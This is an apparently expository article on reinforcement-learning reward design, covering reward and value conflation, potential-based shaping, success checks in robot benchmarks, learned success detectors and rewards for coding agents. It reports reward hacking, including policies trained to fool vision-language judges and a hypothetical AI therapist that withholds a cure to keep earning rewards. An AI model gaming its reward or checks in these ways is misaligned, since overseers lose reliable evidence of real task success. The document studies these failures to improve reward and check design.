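The same mistake is harmless at ε = 1/15 and leads to the worst possible result at ε = 1/100. The agent stays whenever leaving the common state takes more than 19 steps on average. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't help. At ε = 1/100, the designer would have to raise the reward for the terminal goal to more than 101 and leave the others unchanged.

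Marklund and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, define this kind of mistake in terms of reward and value. Let r be the true reward for each state and V its value, meaning how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to earn in total by starting there and acting as well as possible. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some constant k, some positive number c and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k allow for changes of scale that don't affect the best policy. The number β is the degree of conflation, so at β = 1 the proxy treats value entirely as reward.

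With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the value of the middle state is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 19.8 higher. The middle state's own reward is −1, but the state is nearly as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away. A proxy reward of 1 for the middle state corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and any β above about 0.06 is enough to keep the agent in the middle state.

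According to the paper's first theorem, this can happen with any fixed degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step. The proof shows that M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient. For β = 0.01, this means M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300, but much less extreme values can produce the same result. At ε = 1/100, raising M from 20 to 1,000 lowers the β needed from about 0.06 to 0.011. A more valuable goal raises the value of the state before it, so even slight conflation gives that state a large reward.

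Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment fragile in this way. Some states give a high reward but can't be visited often, and others have a high value and are easy to revisit but give a reward well below average. An environment where success ends the episode always has the first property, since the agent can succeed at most once per episode. In their account of Montezuma's Revenge, completing the level ended the game, but the agent could return to the top rung any number of times.

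Another example is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer periods. If it is rewarded for each short success, it might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The games fit the pattern, but nobody varied M or ε in them to test the explanation.

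### Learning the same mistake from people

Developers often learn a reward function from human choices when they can't write one by hand. A person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The usual method, from Christiano and colleagues (2017), then looks for rewards that make the chosen clip's total higher than the other's. It assumes that the probability of choosing the first clip is

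σ(total reward in first clip − total reward in second clip)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

People may also choose a clip because of what they expect to happen next. Someone might prefer a clip where the agent climbs the ladder over one where it stands at the bottom, although it doesn't reach the key in either. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of each clip's last state to the clip's total reward.

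Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if each clip shows a single step, both clips in a comparison start from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states. This is conflation with β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, this reward keeps the agent at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. They say that severe misalignment still follows, though their proof covers only single steps.

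Treating an action's advantage as its reward would be a less harmful misreading of human choices. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the agent's current state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. Knox and other colleagues showed in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policy. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, staying in the middle state would earn about −1.19 per step and moving on would earn 0. But when the learned function only approximated the advantage, agents performed poorly in several episodic tasks.

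### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how a designer can reward progress without changing the best policy. The method, called potential-based shaping, gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential. The potential could be the number of stages completed or a measure of closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

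F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, these payments add the following amount to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum no longer depends on the route the agent took. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. If the potential of the final state is zero, this subtraction is the only difference from the original return.

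Suppose the state beside the open door has a potential of 20 and all other states have a potential of zero. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 for entering that state, 19.8 − 20 = −0.2 for each further step there, and −20 for leaving. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties add up to 19.8 and cancel the reward for entering. This reward subtracts 0.2 for each step the agent waits, whereas the earlier stage reward added 0.2.

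*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than adding potential-based rewards or rescaling the original ones may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of stage rewards to rewards that weren't based on a potential. In the bicycle example, a potential based on distance to the goal would take away reward for riding away from it, so riding in circles would earn nothing overall.

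The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent will find it. If the potential equals the true value of each state, the shaped reward for each action equals its advantage on average, so the agent can identify the best action by looking one step ahead. A potential based on straight-line distance is less useful in a maze. It may draw an untrained agent into a dead end beside the exit, although staying there is still not the best policy. Zhai and colleagues add that designers usually have to approximate a potential with a neural network, which takes extra work, and that one-time stage rewards are easier to set up.

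### The potential where the episode ends

If the final state has a nonzero potential, the agent keeps an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ) when the episode ends after n steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this can reverse the ranking of two exits. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, shaping makes them worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. Shaping therefore favors the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

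The same error can reward an agent for stopping near the goal. Suppose reaching the exit earns 10, and the last move before it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise drops the agent into a pit. The designer sets the potential to 8 on the square beside the exit and to zero at the start, at the exit and in the pit. Without discounting, making the last move earns an average of 7 in total. Waiting beside the exit until time runs out earns 8 if the agent keeps the potential, so waiting is better. If the potential drops to zero when time runs out, waiting earns nothing and the agent should make the last move.

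Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes where the agent passes through it and continues. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero, but found that this doesn't work, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state before that step.

The rule needs an exception when a time limit is only a convenience and training bootstraps from the next state. The return then continues past the cut-off, so the next state should keep its potential. The estimated value of that state is already lower by its potential, because later shaping rewards subtract it. Setting the potential to zero would remove the reward that offsets this subtraction.

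### One-time, repaid and withdrawn bonuses

A bonus for each stage is simpler than a potential, but its effect depends on when the agent receives it and whether the agent can later lose it. In the table, picking up the key earns 1, reaching the exit earns 10, and there is no discounting.

| What the agent does | Bonus for every pick-up | Bonus for first pick-up only | Bonus repaid if key is dropped | Bonus repaid if key is dropped or episode ends |
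|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches key and reaches exit | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Picks up and drops key 50 times, then runs out of time | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds key until time runs out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column matches the returns without any bonus, and it is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

A one-time bonus prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. The program has to track whether it has already given the bonus, which a reward machine can do. But the agent keeps the bonus if it then fails, just as a coding agent keeps partial credit for passing some of a program's tests. This can change which risks are worth taking. Suppose reaching the exit earns 10, and getting the key and opening the door each earn a bonus of 2. On one route, the agent always gets the key and opens the door but reaches the exit only 30% of the time. Another route needs no key and reaches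 the exit 60% of the time. The expected reward is 4 + 3 = 7 on the first route and 6 on the second, so the agent should choose the first even though it succeeds half as often.

Subtracting a stage's bonus when the agent undoes that stage keeps it from gaining by repeating the stage. This requires no record of past bonuses, as long as the state shows whether the agent still holds the key. It also discourages the agent from discarding the key after collecting the bonus. With discounting, however, this scheme isn't the same as potential-based shaping, because the agent gains by delaying the subtraction. Adding b when the agent gets the key and subtracting b when it loses the key is equivalent to shaping plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)b for every step the agent holds the key.

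With b = 20 and γ = 0.99, that extra reward is 0.2 per step, the same amount that made it worthwhile to wait beside the open door. Suppose the agent loses the 20 when it reaches the exit, where it receives 10. Its discounted return is 20 if it stays forever, but 20 − 19.8 + 9.9 = 10.1 if it leaves on the next step.

Another option is to withdraw the bonuses during training, so that the agent is eventually rewarded only for reaching the goal. The best policy can then change abruptly. If the bonus for waiting by the open door falls gradually from 0.2 per step to zero, the best policy is to wait while the bonus is above 0.1 and to leave at once when it is below that. An agent that has always waited may never have reached the exit, and so may have no evidence that leaving is better. But it starts its search next to the exit, which is easier than starting in the other room without the key.

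According to Grześ, potentials can also change during training under fairly mild conditions, as long as the final state's potential is zero. A designer who uses potentials correctly doesn't need to remove them, because they leave the best policy unchanged throughout training.

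## Checking that success has happened

In a grid world, the program tracks which square the agent occupies, so it can detect without error when the agent reaches the exit. With a robot that has to put a mug on a plate, the designer must decide what counts as the mug being on the plate, and when to check.

LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks for robot arms, includes the task of putting a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. Its success check passes when each mug touches its plate and has its centre higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 mm from it horizontally. The 30 mm threshold is a design choice, and so is when to apply the check. The usual test loop applies it at every step and stops the run the first time it passes.

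Both choices can affect training as well as scores. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and note that simulator checks like this one also serve as rewards. One system they describe, SimpleVLA-RL, used the result of the simulator's check as its only reward. Its policy started from a single demonstration per task and reached near-perfect scores.

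### Any step, the last step or a whole second

The most lenient rule counts a run as successful if the goal is true at any step. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to score coding agents (language models that write and run programs) on controlling simulated robots. The evaluator tests the goal at every simulation step and still counts a success if the agent later undoes it. It doesn't tell the agent about the success or end the episode, so the agent has to decide when it has finished. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0% of trials on one set of seven tasks. The paper doesn't report how many of those successes lasted.

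Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, apply the same rule to robots trained by reinforcement learning, and say that earlier work does too. A robot told to pick up a can succeeds if it visibly lifts the can at any point, even if it drops the can afterwards. This rule is reasonable for "pick up the can" but works poorly for "put the mug on the plate", since the mug is meant to stay there.

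Both groups use the rule only for evaluation. As a reward, it would teach an agent to reach the goal but not to stay there. If the episode ends at the first success, the agent never experiences what happens next. If the episode continues, nothing the agent does after the reward changes its return, even knocking the mug off.

A stricter rule is to check all the goals only at a fixed end point. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that load and unload conveyor belts, and sets this point in advance from the conveyor's timetable, with an allowance for the last movement. This suits the task because a part has to stay in its slot when its carrier starts moving again, and a check at the moment of placement would pass a part that slides out a second later.

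Looking only at the final state can credit a robot for things it didn't do. Some slots in these tasks are already full at the start, and one score is the share of parts correctly in place at the end, so a robot that did nothing would average 12.3%. The five policies Sung and colleagues tested scored between 11.2% and 12.5%, and none completed a single task in 360 attempts. Four of them transferred no parts and ended slightly below 12.3%, so they must have dislodged some of the original parts. A separate score, which counts only newly transferred parts, shows the failure clearly. A training reward for each full slot would have the same flaw as the first evaluation score.

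The third rule requires the goal to stay true for some time, such as ten steps, one second or five seconds. (The temporal operators described earlier can express this.) Each rule makes its own mistakes:

| When the goal must be true | A run that wrongly passes | A run that wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| At any step | The gripper lowers the mug onto the plate, then carries it off | None because of timing |
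| At a fixed end point | The mug is sliding across the plate as time runs out | The robot presses a doorbell, and the button springs back |
| Throughout one second | The gripper holds the mug on the plate for a second, then carries it off | The robot presses the doorbell for half a second |

Requiring the goal to stay true for longer excludes more accidental successes but makes the reward harder to earn. Suppose a robot takes 20 control steps per second and is unsteady enough to have a 2% chance of losing the goal at each step. Its chance of keeping the goal is 82% for half a second (0.98¹⁰), 67% for one second, and 13% for five seconds. The requirement also delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, waiting five seconds reduces the reward to 37% of its value. The agent's input should include how long the goal has been true, just as it should include the time left before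 a real deadline.

### One second after success

Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, measured how much it matters when success is checked. SPECOLA is a tool that monitors conditions on a simulator's measurements while a robot policy runs. They used it on OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model had passed LIBERO's check on the two-mug task in 47 of 50 runs. They reproduced each successful run exactly up to the moment it first passed the check, then let the policy continue for 20 more control steps, or one second.

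The goal stayed true for the whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one of the others, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper. The check passed, and the robot then lifted the mug again by 26.5 mm.

Counting only sustained successes would lower the policy's score from 94% to 32%, but that probably underestimates how often it does the task. The test starts at the first moment of success, so it also fails a robot that touches the plate, adjusts its grip and puts the mug down properly two seconds later, or one that briefly loses contact while the mug settles. Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude only that some of the 47 verdicts came too early and that some of the runs may really be failures. Continuing each run until the robot had let go and moved away would give a better estimate.

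The experiment also doesn't show that the check caused the behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT learned from demonstrations, so it hadn't received a reward for touching the plate early. But a policy trained with this check as its reward would get full credit for the run in which the robot lifted the mug again.

Adding a condition may work better than lengthening the hold. If the check also required the gripper to be open and clear of the mug, it would immediately reject a mug that is still in the gripper. Mu and colleagues' reward for opening cabinet doors similarly required the door to be still as well as open.

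However, extra conditions can reject good runs. In a bowl-stacking task from another benchmark, RoboDojo, success requires three stacked, upright bowls and both arms back within 15 cm and 20° of where they started. A policy called π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 runs. In one of its six failures, the bowls were stacked and upright but the arms hadn't returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The benchmark gave both runs the same partial score of 15 out of 100, although someone who cares only about the bowls would count the first as a success.

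### Failing by a few millimetres

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close the run came to the threshold, so SPECOLA also calculates a margin, known in temporal logic as robustness. For the condition "less than 30 mm from the centre", the margin is 30 mm minus the distance, so a mug 28 mm away has a margin of +2 mm and one 33 mm away has a margin of −3 mm. When several conditions must all be true, the overall margin is the lowest of their margins. When a condition must stay true for a second, the overall margin is the lowest margin during that second.

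Mensah and Kress-Gazit used these margins to compare two policies on the two-mug task. VLA-Adapter passed in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. All five of π0.5's failures missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, with both mugs resting on their plates. These runs satisfied the written instruction, and counting them as successes raises π0.5 from 90% to 100%, the same as VLA-Adapter.

The original difference was weak evidence anyway. If two equally good policies fail five times between them in 100 runs, all five failures will belong to the same policy about 6% of the time. Threshold errors are more worrying than chance variation because more runs don't remove them. A policy that tends to put mugs 32 mm from the centre will fail the check however many times the researchers repeat the test.

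Another LIBERO task, putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, has no such easy correction. One run passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although both puddings ended up just inside the basket, less than a pudding's width apart. Two other runs were clearer: one policy put the pudding well inside, with a margin of +57.9 mm, and another put a juice carton in the basket instead, which gave −448.5 mm. A success rate counts each pair as one pass and one failure. A designer could relax the threshold by 15 mm, but would then have to apply it to every run of every policy and look at the runs that newly pass, because inspecting only one policy's failures can only raise that policy's score.

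A check can also correctly detect that a robot reached its goal but ignore whether it did so safely. In a task of turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. Mensah and Kress-Gazit added a force limit of 140 N, based on a technical specification for robots that work near people. Of the successful runs, 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's and 47 of π0.5's exceeded the limit, always while the robot's finger was pressing the stove's button. Many of these were brief peaks, so they also tried a rule that allowed up to 280 N if the force fell below 140 N within half a second. Only 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's runs and 12 of π0.5's broke that rule. The number of runs counted as dangerous therefore also depends heavily on a threshold.

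In a simulator, the margin can serve as a reward, as Wan and colleagues describe. An agent that misses by 3 mm then earns more than one that misses by 400 mm, which helps it learn. But the agent also earns more for centring the mug perfectly than for placing it acceptably, unless the designer caps the reward once the margin is comfortably positive. Taking the lowest margin is also arbitrary when the conditions have different units. If a bowl is 1 cm inside its position limit and 5° inside its tilt limit, the position margin is lower, because 1 is less than 5. Measured in millimetres, the position margin is 10, so the tilt margin is lower.

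### Learned success detectors

These checks rely on exact positions, which are available in a simulator but which a real robot can only estimate from its sensors. Wan and colleagues report that pretrained vision-language models have become the usual substitute on real robots. Some systems instead use a classifier trained on images that people have labelled as successes or failures. AutoEval, for example, runs a policy for a fixed time and then classifies the final state, so it can test a robot for 24 hours without supervision. ConRFT uses a similar classifier to provide the reward for training a real robot. TOPReward gives a model a video of the robot and uses the probability that the model would answer that the task is complete.

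Learned detectors make mistakes that people rarely make. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which leading models, used to assign rewards, classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

Even an accurate detector can give most of its rewards to failures if success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of episodes, and a detector recognises every success but also accepts 3% of failures. In 1,000 episodes, there are 20 successes and 980 failures. The detector accepts all 20 successes and about 29 of the failures, so only 20 of the 49 rewarded episodes, or about 40%, are real successes. In general, the share is

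pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

where p is the policy's true success rate, t is the share of successes the detector accepts, and f is the share of failures it accepts. The table assumes t = 1.

| True success rate | Real successes among rewarded episodes, f = 3% | Same, f = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.7% |

The first row describes the untrained agent in the key-and-door task, which would receive about 240 false rewards for each real one. A success rate of 2% is also realistic, since a pretrained robot policy started at that rate on a long task in a cluttered scene in one experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

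The detector's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. When 2% of episodes succeed, the detector above classifies 97% of episodes correctly, but one that rejected every episode would classify 98% correctly. For at least 90% of rewards to go to real successes, the detector could accept no more than about 0.23% of failures.

The rule for when success counts also affects the error rate. If success at any frame counts, rare errors add up over an episode, like the false alarms in a reward machine. A detector that is wrong on one frame in 1,000, independently each time, will mark 39% of failed 500-frame episodes as successes. Requiring ten positive frames in a row would remove almost all of these errors, but it would not help when the gripper hides the mug from the camera, because the detector may then make the same error in every frame.

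### What training does with the errors

If false rewards are equally likely for every kind of failure, they slow learning, but a higher success rate still earns a higher expected reward. For example, if 3% of failures are rewarded (f = 3%) and every success is recognized, a policy with success rate p has an expected reward of 0.03 + 0.97p. An agent with enough episodes should still learn the task.

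Now suppose that all the false rewards come from one behaviour, such as holding the mug in front of the camera so that it seems to be on the plate. The policy does this in 3% of its failed episodes, and this always fools the detector. Policy-gradient training then reinforces the trick in 29 of the 49 rewarded episodes and placing the mug in only 20, so the policy comes to favour the trick even though both behaviours earn the same reward. If the detector also misses one real success in ten, the trick earns 1 on average and placing the mug earns 0.9, so even perfect training would produce a policy that uses the trick.

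The detector's error rate also changes as the policy trains. The detector accepted 3% of failures when the policy was new. After training, nearly every failed episode may contain the trick, and the detector would then accept nearly all of them.

Schroeder and colleagues showed something close to this with trained policies. Their judges estimated progress towards the goal as a percentage instead of answering yes or no. The robots began with random actions on 40 tasks, most simulated, and received no reward except the judge's estimates. They reached at least 50% success on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini.

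To find out why, the researchers compared the highest progress each judge had reported with the highest true reward the policy had reached. In most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini, the reported progress was high but the true reward was low. These judges sometimes classified hidden objects as lifted, or objects near the gripper as grasped, and the policies learned to create those situations. In a review of 100 runs across all the judges, false reports of success were the main error in 42% of failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, though these percentages are rough because the sample was small.

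The reward scheme probably made this worse. At every step, the robot received a reward proportional to its estimated total progress, up to a limit. It therefore kept earning reward for as long as it held a pose in which the task looked nearly finished, such as waiting beside the open door. Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping but found the simpler reward sufficient.

The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, is a smaller model trained to reason about robot videos, and it led to at least 50% success on 24 tasks. They trained it partly on failed attempts, which they made by inserting random actions into good demonstrations. When they used only good demonstrations, some with sections played backwards, policies learned to fool the judge much more often. Training on real failures evidently helped the judge distinguish a gripper near a handle from one that has pulled the handle.

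SOLE-R1 made the opposite mistake more often. In 34% of its failures, the main error was missing a brief event, such as a first contact or a latch releasing, so the reward stayed flat and the robot had nothing to learn from. A stricter judge rewards tricks less, but it can also fail to reward the first real progress of a robot early in training. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may judge videos better, but a policy trained on their judgments would still tend to exploit any remaining errors.

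For checks that read exact positions at the end of a run, the evidence is thinner. Wan and colleagues say that researchers have shown models learning to satisfy such a check without doing the task only for language models on reasoning problems, not for robot policies. (Faulty software tests create the same risk for coding agents.)

### How to validate a check

Wan and colleagues argue that checks become less trustworthy as they become easier and quicker to run. A person watching the robot comes closest to judging what the designer intended, but can't watch millions of episodes. A program with exact positions takes almost no effort to run, but it works mainly in simulators and is only as good as its conditions. A learned model can judge every frame of a real video, but its errors depend on its training data. The easiest signal to obtain is the policy's own confidence, but it measures whether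 the behaviour is familiar to the policy, so it can be high during a familiar kind of failure.

A learned judge can still be slow. In tests by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-5 took about nine seconds per frame, or three minutes for a 20-frame episode, while SOLE-R1 took one second per frame. On the real robot, the researchers had GPT-5 judge only half the frames, which makes it easier to miss a brief event.

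The most common way to validate a check is to compare its verdicts with human labels. Wan and colleagues found that researchers make these comparisons on anywhere from a hundred clips to a few thousand runs, usually report a single agreement rate, and seldom report how often the human labels were wrong. A hundred clips are too few to validate a check that will be used as a reward. A check that accepts 3% of failures has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 failed runs. To show with 95% confidence that a check accepts fewer than 0.23% of failures, the level needed in the example above, researchers would have to test it on about 1,300 failed runs and find no errors.

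The test runs also have to resemble the runs the detector will judge. One study in the survey tested the same detector on recorded videos and on videos generated by a model of the environment, and found that its accuracy differed by eight percentage points. Training causes a similar mismatch, because it moves the policy towards situations that were rare in the original test. Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee on their error rate, but the guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same source as the test runs, which is no longer true once the policy has trained against the detector.

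A second method is to train a policy with the check and measure how good the policy becomes. This is closer to what the designer wants to know, but few researchers do it because each measurement requires a full training run. It also requires a way to judge the policy other than the check itself.

The third is to look for failed runs that the check accepts as successes. Wan and colleagues consider this essential for a check that will serve as a reward. Some errors are acceptable in a check that only ranks finished policies, if they average out, but training will reinforce any error that earns reward. They propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy with both the training check and a panel of checks not used in training. If success rises from 20% to 80% on the training check but only to 35% on the panel, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. The survey found no shared benchmark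 that tests robot detectors in this way.

The panel can make the same mistakes as the training check, particularly if all the models use the same camera. Another recommendation is to have people label runs from both the beginning and the end of training, so that any rise in the detector's error rate shows. In the example of the mug held in front of the camera, labels from the beginning would show the detector accepting 3% of failures, and labels from the end would show it accepting nearly all of them.

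## Rewarding language-model agents on long tasks

A language model can work as an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes. For example, the model writes a command to open a file, and the program returns the contents. The model then edits a line, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again. Each exchange is one turn, and a long task takes many turns. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix software bugs, and one of their models took an average of 84 turns per attempt.

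When the attempt ends, a program runs a set of tests on the result. The usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a repair with one wrong line gets the same reward as no repair. As *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, every step of a failed attempt gets the same negative credit, even if it was correct.

### Eight attempts at one task

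Developers often train these agents with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

This advantage compares an attempt with its group, rather than an action with the value of a state. Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

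Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure.

| Successes among eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
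| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that with a two-valued reward, only groups that contain both a success and a failure give nonzero advantages. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts, that is 8% when p is 1%, 34% when p is 5% and 83% when p is 20%.

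Changing the two reward values doesn't help. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average in the example becomes −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.661, so the success gets 1.75 ÷ 0.661 = 2.65 again. Rewards of 100 and −5 give the same result.

Kaddour (2026) explains in *Target Policy Optimization* why developers standardise scores in this way. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 rank three attempts the same way as 100, 0 and −100, and the size of an update shouldn't depend on arbitrary units. But standardising also magnifies small differences. If each passed test earns the same reward, and seven attempts pass 40 of 50 tests while one passes 41, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had passed every test and the others had passed none.

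Groups without a learning signal are common. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), they made up 74% of the training groups on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, trained agents to buy products in a simulated online shop, and early in training over 90% of steps had an advantage of zero. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained agents to work in a computer terminal and found that about 40% of groups contained only zero rewards. They discarded groups in which all rewards were equal and sampled new ones until the batch was full. This can take many extra attempts even when the tasks are easy, because a group of eight successes provides no learning signal either. As the model got better at one older dataset, filling a batch took up to seven times the minimum number of attempts.

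### Where a binary reward is enough

Ivison and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on about 13,600 generated terminal tasks and rewarded it only for the outcome, although some tasks used a continuous score instead of pass or fail. Hou and colleagues used a strictly binary reward for fixing bugs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. They used the same comparison within groups, with 16 attempts in each, although their model isn't a language agent. The table gives success rates in per cent.

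| Model and test | Before training | After training on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| 8B model, SWE-bench Verified | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 9B model, SWE-bench Verified | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| Video model, mazes | 66.1 | 72.9 |
| Video model, FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 |

(Terminal-Bench consists of tasks in a computer terminal, SWE-bench Verified of real bug reports from open-source projects. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid.)

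The two puzzles differ mainly in how often the untrained model succeeds. At a success rate of 2.4%, about two thirds of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, even if all FlowFree puzzles were equally hard. When Zhu and colleagues also rewarded partly correct solutions, success on FlowFree rose to 7.9%. Success on mazes was 72.2% with this more detailed reward, no better than with the binary one.

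An average success rate can hide how few groups contain both successes and failures. Hou and colleagues' 8B model solved about 11% of its training tasks at the start. If every task were equally hard, more than half of the groups of eight attempts would be mixed. But the model succeeded on 99.4% of attempts at 342 easy tasks and at most 0.5% of attempts at the other 2,858, so nearly all groups contained only successes or only failures. Training still raised success on the medium tasks from 0.5% to 10.9% and on the hard ones from 0.2% to 6.4%, so the model learned something even from rare successes.

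A developer can make success more frequent without changing the reward. An 8B model trained to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts scored 21.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and further training with a binary reward raised this to 24.4%. With SPLICE, a method from Hou and colleagues, the 8B model reached 25.7% and a 9B model reached 61.2%. When every attempt at a task fails, the stronger model chooses a point in one failed attempt and writes three short continuations from there. The model in training finishes each continuation three times, then learns to imitate the continuations that led to at least one success, giving more weight to those that succeeded more often. Because SPLICE needs a stronger model to write the continuations, it's less useful to a developer whose own model is already among the best.

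The learning algorithm also affects how well a model learns from a given reward. Kaddour trained small networks to reverse a sequence of symbols and rewarded only a perfect answer. With two possible symbols, a random answer of length 10 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Under GRPO, the error rate rose from 14.5% at length 7 to 50.4% at length 10. Kaddour's method also uses groups of eight answers, but calculates in advance how far each answer's probability should move. Its error rates at those lengths were 6.9% and 7.4%, so GRPO's failures at length 10 were not all due to the reward.

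Training can also stall when agents run out of turns or time. *SWE-Master* (2026) at first gave zero reward to agents that reached the limit before submitting a repair, even if they had made progress. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The developers then submitted whatever repair existed at the limit and multiplied its test result by a factor α. With α = 0.5, a correct repair that the agent never submitted would earn 0.5. They excluded attempts in which the software environment failed to start, since the agent had not caused the failure.

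### Credit for passing some of the tests

Most repairs have to pass many tests, but the share of tests passed can be a misleading measure of progress. In one failed attempt from Hou and colleagues' training, the agent had to fix an error that occurred when a program saved an empty array. Its repair passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug itself. It would score 472 ÷ 473, or 99.8%, although the bug remained. An agent that changed nothing would presumably score 99.6%, because the existing tests check things that already worked.

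Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, measured how much reward this kind of scoring gives to failures. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on terminal tasks, grouped into families of similar tasks. Their first reward was

P ÷ D

where P is the number of checks passed and D is a typical large number of checks for that family. Finishing the task earned no bonus. They later audited 4,352 attempts, of which 3,104 had failed. The failures had received 50.09% of all the reward. In 158 cases a failure had scored 1 or more, and 48 failures had passed every scenario check that ran but not the final gate that decides success.

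Failures received 50% of the total reward, but this overstates the problem because they outnumbered successes by about 2.5 to 1. They received 0.41 on average, compared with 1.01 for successes. Yang and colleagues also used a value network's predictions as a baseline, so a failure that received about the predicted reward had little effect on training. High-scoring failures are the greater concern, since training would encourage an agent to repeat them.

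The replacement reward is

S + P ÷ (P + D′)

where S is 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, and D′ is an adjusted version of D. The fraction is always below 1, so every failure scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1. The table shows the effect when D and D′ are both 20.

| Attempt | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails, passes 5 checks | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fails, passes 30 checks | 1.50 | 0.60 |
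| Succeeds, passes 10 checks | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Succeeds, passes 20 checks | 1.00 | 1.50 |

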